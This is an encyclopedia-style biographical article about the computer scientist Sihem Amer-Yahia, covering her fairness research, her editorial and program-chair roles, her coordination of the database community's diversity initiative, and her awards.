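Amer-Yahia has spoken and written about these subjects for audiences outside computer science. According to *Keynotes and Talks*, she spoke about web workers to Grenoble's chamber of trades in 2018 and about algorithmic discrimination at a public library in the city in 2022. In February 2020 she, Amélie Favreau and Juliette Sénéchal published an article for the general public in *binaire*, a blog hosted by *Le Monde*, on the risks of data and algorithms. Her press list also includes two pieces from December 2019 titled "Le testing algorithmique". In French, "testing" means checking for discrimination by, for example, sending an employer applications that differ only in the candidate's name. Also listed are a September 2019 post on SIGMOD's blog and a January 2022 article whose title is a question about whether algorithms are "artificial injustice".

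In the CNRS booklet, she asks in French, "What would we be without computing, and what would computing be without us?" She says that she wants to model human behaviour, including why people give opinions and what biases they have. Her examples of social computing are mostly public ones, such as estimating whether an offender will reoffend and analysing how pupils use Parcoursup, the French system for university applications. She adds that such work brings computer scientists into contact with lawyers, sociologists, psychologists and others.

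Amer-Yahia objects to a view of online labour markets in which people are "low-level agents, in the service of broader AI goals". She wants workers to get help from people and machines, gain skills and feel safe. She thinks researchers share the responsibility because they can build tools to assess fairness and help workers find jobs that teach them something. In *Making AI Machines Work for Humans in FoW* ("future of work"), Amer-Yahia, Basu Roy and colleagues (2020) extended the argument to ordinary workplaces and unpaid work. They expected people to trust AI systems more if the systems were designed around human needs.

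### Recent work

Amer-Yahia's research on fairness has since moved from job sites to reviews. Someone looking for a restaurant may read only the first few reviews of the first few places, so the people who wrote them have more influence than other reviewers. *R-Fairness* (Balzotti, Firmani and colleagues, 2025), which she co-authored, measures which groups get this exposure. Its system sends artificial queries to a review site and collects the ranked items and their reviews. It then infers the reviewers' groups, partly from what they wrote, and compares the groups' exposure. Experiments on real data showed that the ranking of the items affects the result and that some common measures of fairness are more robust than others. As with the TaskRabbit photographs, a wrong guess about someone's group can distort the comparison.

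Her interest in workers' skills has led to research on education. In 2025 she, Nassim Bouarour and Idir Benouaret published a method for choosing a learner's next test. To keep the difficulty at a useful level, it weighs three things, including the learner's predicted performance and ability. One version combines them using fixed rules, while another learns during use which combination works best. In experiments with simulated learners, more of them mastered the material with the second version. The researchers have not yet shown that it works as well for real students, who can get tired or lose interest.

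Amer-Yahia's work on data exploration now involves large language models, the technology behind chatbots. She lists "conversation pathways with LLMs" among her research interests, and in 2023 she contributed to a published panel discussion, *From Large Language Models to Databases and Back*. She is also a partner in two European projects that she lists as starting in 2025. DataGEMS develops systems for discovering data sets, which help users find data that might contain an answer before they query it. ARMADA is a network for training researchers. Georgia Koutrika of the Athena Research Center in Greece co-supervises three of Amer-Yahia's doctoral students.

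## Community roles, editorial posts and honours

Database researchers publish much of their best work at conferences, where reviewers read full papers and reject most of them. The people who organise the reviewing therefore have a good deal of influence over the field. Amer-Yahia was already organising reviews while at Yahoo! Research, and the VLDB Endowment (2010) listed her as a trustee in January of that year.

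A conference's program chair recruits a committee of reviewers, assigns submissions to them, settles disagreements and decides which papers to accept. At a journal, the editor-in-chief oversees reviewing and passes each paper to an associate or area editor, who finds reviewers and recommends a decision.

Trustees of the VLDB Endowment govern the VLDB conference and its publications. According to the Endowment's *Board of Trustees*, the 21 elected trustees are the legal guardians of its charter. They serve unpaid six-year terms, and a third of the seats change hands every two years. In 2018, the Endowment created a strategy committee to plan innovations for the conference while keeping it consistent from year to year (*VLDB Committees*). SIGMOD's elected officers similarly oversee its conferences and publications (UMass Amherst, *Meliou elected ACM SIGMOD vice chair*), and sit on an executive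 committee with others such as journal editors and program chairs.

Amer-Yahia's main posts, in order of starting date, are:

| Years | Post |
|---|---|
| 2010–2012 | Member, SIGMOD executive committee |
| 2010–2014 | Associate editor, *VLDB Journal* |
| 2010–2015 | Trustee, VLDB Endowment |
| 2010–2019 | Area editor, *Information Systems* |
| 2011–2015 | Associate editor, *ACM Transactions on Database Systems* (TODS) |
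| 2014 | Program chair, EDBT, a European database conference |
| 2014–2020 | Editor-in-chief for Europe and Africa, *VLDB Journal* |
| 2020–2023 | Coordinator, diversity initiative |
| 2021 | Program chair, ICDE, the IEEE's data engineering conference |
| 2022–2026 | Vice president, VLDB Endowment |
| 2022–2027 | Trustee, VLDB Endowment (second term) |
| 2023 | Program chair, SIGMOD |

Some of these dates are uncertain. The TODS dates come from Amer-Yahia's home page, but another biography gives 2017 as the end of her term. Her page has her vice-presidency ending in 2026, while the Endowment gives 2025. Both could be right if she handed over early in 2026.

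She also chaired the committee for ACM's Grace Murray Hopper Award (2016–2019) and joined the scientific advisory board of the Max Planck Institute for Informatics (2018–2026). In 2024 she was general chair of DASFAA, another database conference. Her more recent conference work includes workshops at ICDE 2025 and tutorials at EDBT in 2025 and 2026.

### The diversity initiative

From its start until the end of 2023, Amer-Yahia coordinated DEI@DB, the database community's diversity, equity and inclusion initiative. Her home page dates the role from 2020, while SIGMOD's *Awards* (2024) dates it from 2021. The two dates may be only a few weeks apart, since DEI@DB's *Diversity, Equity and Inclusion in Database Conferences* lists the first meeting on 11 December 2020.

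The initiative began as a joint project of SIGMOD and VLDB, and 11 conferences were taking part by 2023. It aims to make everyone at these conferences feel included, whatever their background or scientific perspective. Each conference appoints one or more diversity chairs, who organise that year's activities. A central group advises them and keeps a record of what earlier chairs did, which is useful because conference organisers change every year. *Diversity and Inclusion Activities in Database Conferences* (Amer-Yahia, Amsterdamer et al., 2022), the report on 2021, has 33 authors.

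Much of the activity was talks, panels and mentoring. At VLDB 2022, 35 people, 15 of them women, attended a session where experienced researchers advised students and younger colleagues. Separately, 14 pairs began a mentoring programme of eight meetings, intended especially for people who could not travel to the conference. At SIGMOD the same year, a workshop helped students from underrepresented groups improve their résumés (Amer-Yahia, Agrawal and colleagues, *Diversity, Equity and Inclusion Activities in Database Conferences*, on 2022). EDBT and its sister conference ICDT waived 24 registration fees in 2023.

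The initiative also published advice on writing papers and preparing talks, such as using gender-neutral language and charts that colour-blind readers can follow. Some conferences then added this advice to their review process. SIGMOD 2023 asked reviewers whether each submission complied with its diversity guidelines, and DEBS, a smaller conference, marked papers in its 2022 proceedings according to their compliance. Reviewers can check a chart fairly easily, but they may disagree about whether an example excludes anyone. Amer-Yahia and her co-authors do not report how often papers failed to comply or whether this affected their chances of acceptance.

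In April 2021 the group held a meeting about a dispute over the Turing Award, computing's best-known prize, which had just gone to the database researcher Jeffrey Ullman. At VLDB that year, the sociologist Gisèle Sapiro analysed the controversy in a talk on how an author's ethics relate to their work, and recommended that the community write a code of ethics. The initiative introduced one in 2022. It also merged with DBCares, a service that SIGMOD and the VLDB Endowment had set up to make reporting harassment less intimidating.

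### What the surveys could measure

The initiative surveyed people at conferences to find out who attended and what they wanted. In 2021, few people answered:

| Conference | Attendees | Respondents | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDBT | 437 | 77 | 18% |
| ICDE | 612 | 39 | 6% |
| SIGMOD | 1,819 | 86 | 5% |
| VLDB | 1,045 | 142 | 14% |
| MDM | 332 | 332 | 100% |

MDM, a conference on mobile data, linked its survey to registration. The other conferences' surveys were voluntary, and people who care about diversity may have been more likely to respond. SIGMOD's 2023 survey had 984 respondents but used its own questions, so the organisers could not combine its results with those of other conferences.

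Amer-Yahia, Agrawal and colleagues wrote in their report for 2023 that about a third of survey respondents at EDBT/ICDT and ADBIS were women. In the report for 2024, Barret, Bhowmick and colleagues put the figure at 32% across five conferences. Trends are hard to read from these numbers because the set of conferences keeps changing. For instance, the share of students rose from 18% to 28% between the two reports, but the later surveys included AMW, a workshop that gave grants mainly to graduate students in Mexico.

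Opinions about the community also depended on who answered. Most of the audience at a VLDB 2021 panel on diversity thought database research was less diverse and inclusive than other fields. In a survey after SIGMOD 2024, 96% of respondents called the community supportive. But only 67 people replied, and the survey could not reach anyone who had stayed away because they felt unwelcome.

*How Inclusive are We?*, by Bonifati, Mior and colleagues, used published papers to analyse gender diversity at database venues. These alone can't show whether reviewers reject women's work more often, because that also requires data on rejected submissions. The initiative was therefore developing a tool to compare acceptance rates by gender. It relied on a commercial service, supplemented by manual labels, to assign authors a gender, which carried the same risk of wrong guesses as in the TaskRabbit study.

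### Who reviews the papers

The report for 2023 also examined where program committee members had gone to secondary school or university, as a rough proxy for ethnicity. The largest group from a single country made up about 29% of the committee at SIGMOD, 43% at VLDB and 55% at ICDE. VLDB and ICDE were becoming less diverse by this measure. SIGMOD did best in the year Amer-Yahia was its program chair, though one year's figures can't show how much of that was due to her.

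The proxy is crude, since it puts everyone educated in the United States into one group. Like the TaskRabbit rankings, the figures are also hard to interpret without knowing the pool of candidates, here where all the qualified reviewers had studied. In *How Diverse Are Our Conference Review Boards?*, Sourav Bhowmick and Divesh Srivastava later compared four data management conferences on four dimensions of diversity and found that the smaller ones had made significant progress while the larger ones were struggling. Bhowmick belonged to the initiative's core group, and Srivastava, Amer-Yahia's co-author at AT&T Labs, was president of the VLDB Endowment while she was vice president.

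In a field where people work together this often, many reviewers have ties to the authors they judge. Conferences ask people to declare these conflicts of interest, but not everyone does. In the 2021 report, Amer-Yahia and colleagues wrote that reviewers with a conflict often ignored or played down serious problems other reviewers had raised. Some accepted only papers by authors they had ties to and rejected the rest. If those authors come from the reviewer's own country, this also works against diversity. A reviewer and an author can secretly agree to help each other, so hiding the authors' names is not enough.

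Several conferences used CLOSET, a program Bhowmick developed, to look for undeclared conflicts of interest. One simple check is whether a reviewer and an author have written papers together. At some venues, more than 20% of submissions had at least one undeclared conflict.

At ICDE 2022, the program chairs replaced conflicted reviewers by hand, but some replacements had conflicts of their own. The chairs had to run CLOSET four times in one reviewing cycle, which took ten days and delayed the conference's schedule. VLDB 2024 tried showing authors a list of likely conflicts to confirm, but many apparently never checked it. Only some conferences penalize undeclared conflicts, though researchers in a survey cited by Barret and colleagues strongly supported penalties such as rejecting the paper without review.

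CLOSET is slightly older than the initiative, which promoted it, but it probably had the most direct effect of anything described in the annual reports because it changed who reviewed particular papers. For most other activities, the reports give attendance figures or describe the reception, but do not track whether mentoring helped people publish or stay in the field.

A new group took over in January 2024, with Genoveva Vargas-Solar of CNRS as coordinator. Conferences became responsible for much of the routine work, including surveys and codes of conduct. SIGMOD offered childcare in 2024, and ADBIS tried a checklist for inclusive writing in 2025. Vargas-Solar was still SIGMOD's diversity coordinator in June 2026, according to SIGMOD's list of officers.

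### Awards for research and for service

Most of Amer-Yahia's honours are for research. ACM named her a Distinguished Member in 2017, recognising that year's group for scientific, engineering and educational contributions to computing. In 2020 she received the CNRS Silver Medal, which goes to researchers with a reputation in France and abroad for the originality, quality and importance of their work. Her CNRS profile also lists a 2018 best-paper award from a data science conference.

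She won three more awards in 2024. The IEEE's Technical Committee on Data Engineering (TCDE) gave her its Impact Award for helping to lay "the interdisciplinary data engineering foundations of social computing and crowdsourcing", according to ICDE's *Award Recipients* (2024). The citation covers her work from Yahoo! onwards but not her research on XML.

The SIGMOD Contributions Award recognises service through research funding, education and professional services, and SIGMOD has a separate award for research innovations, according to the Laboratoire d'Informatique de Grenoble's *2024 ACM SIGMOD contributions award* (2024). The official reason for Amer-Yahia's award was her work on diversity, equity and inclusion in the database research community, with no mention of her editing or her work as a program chair.

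The VLDB Women in Database Research Award is mainly for research, although the VLDB Endowment counts leadership in the community as "a plus". The Endowment's list of winners does not include the reasons for each award. Amer-Yahia was vice president of the Endowment when she won. The current rules bar self-nomination and require three letters from people with no direct connection to the nominee, but they do not exclude the Endowment's officers.

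In 2026 Amer-Yahia served on the TCDE awards committee, according to ICDE (2026). That year's Impact Award went to Sharad Mehrotra of the University of California, Irvine, for work on cloud data management and multimedia retrieval.
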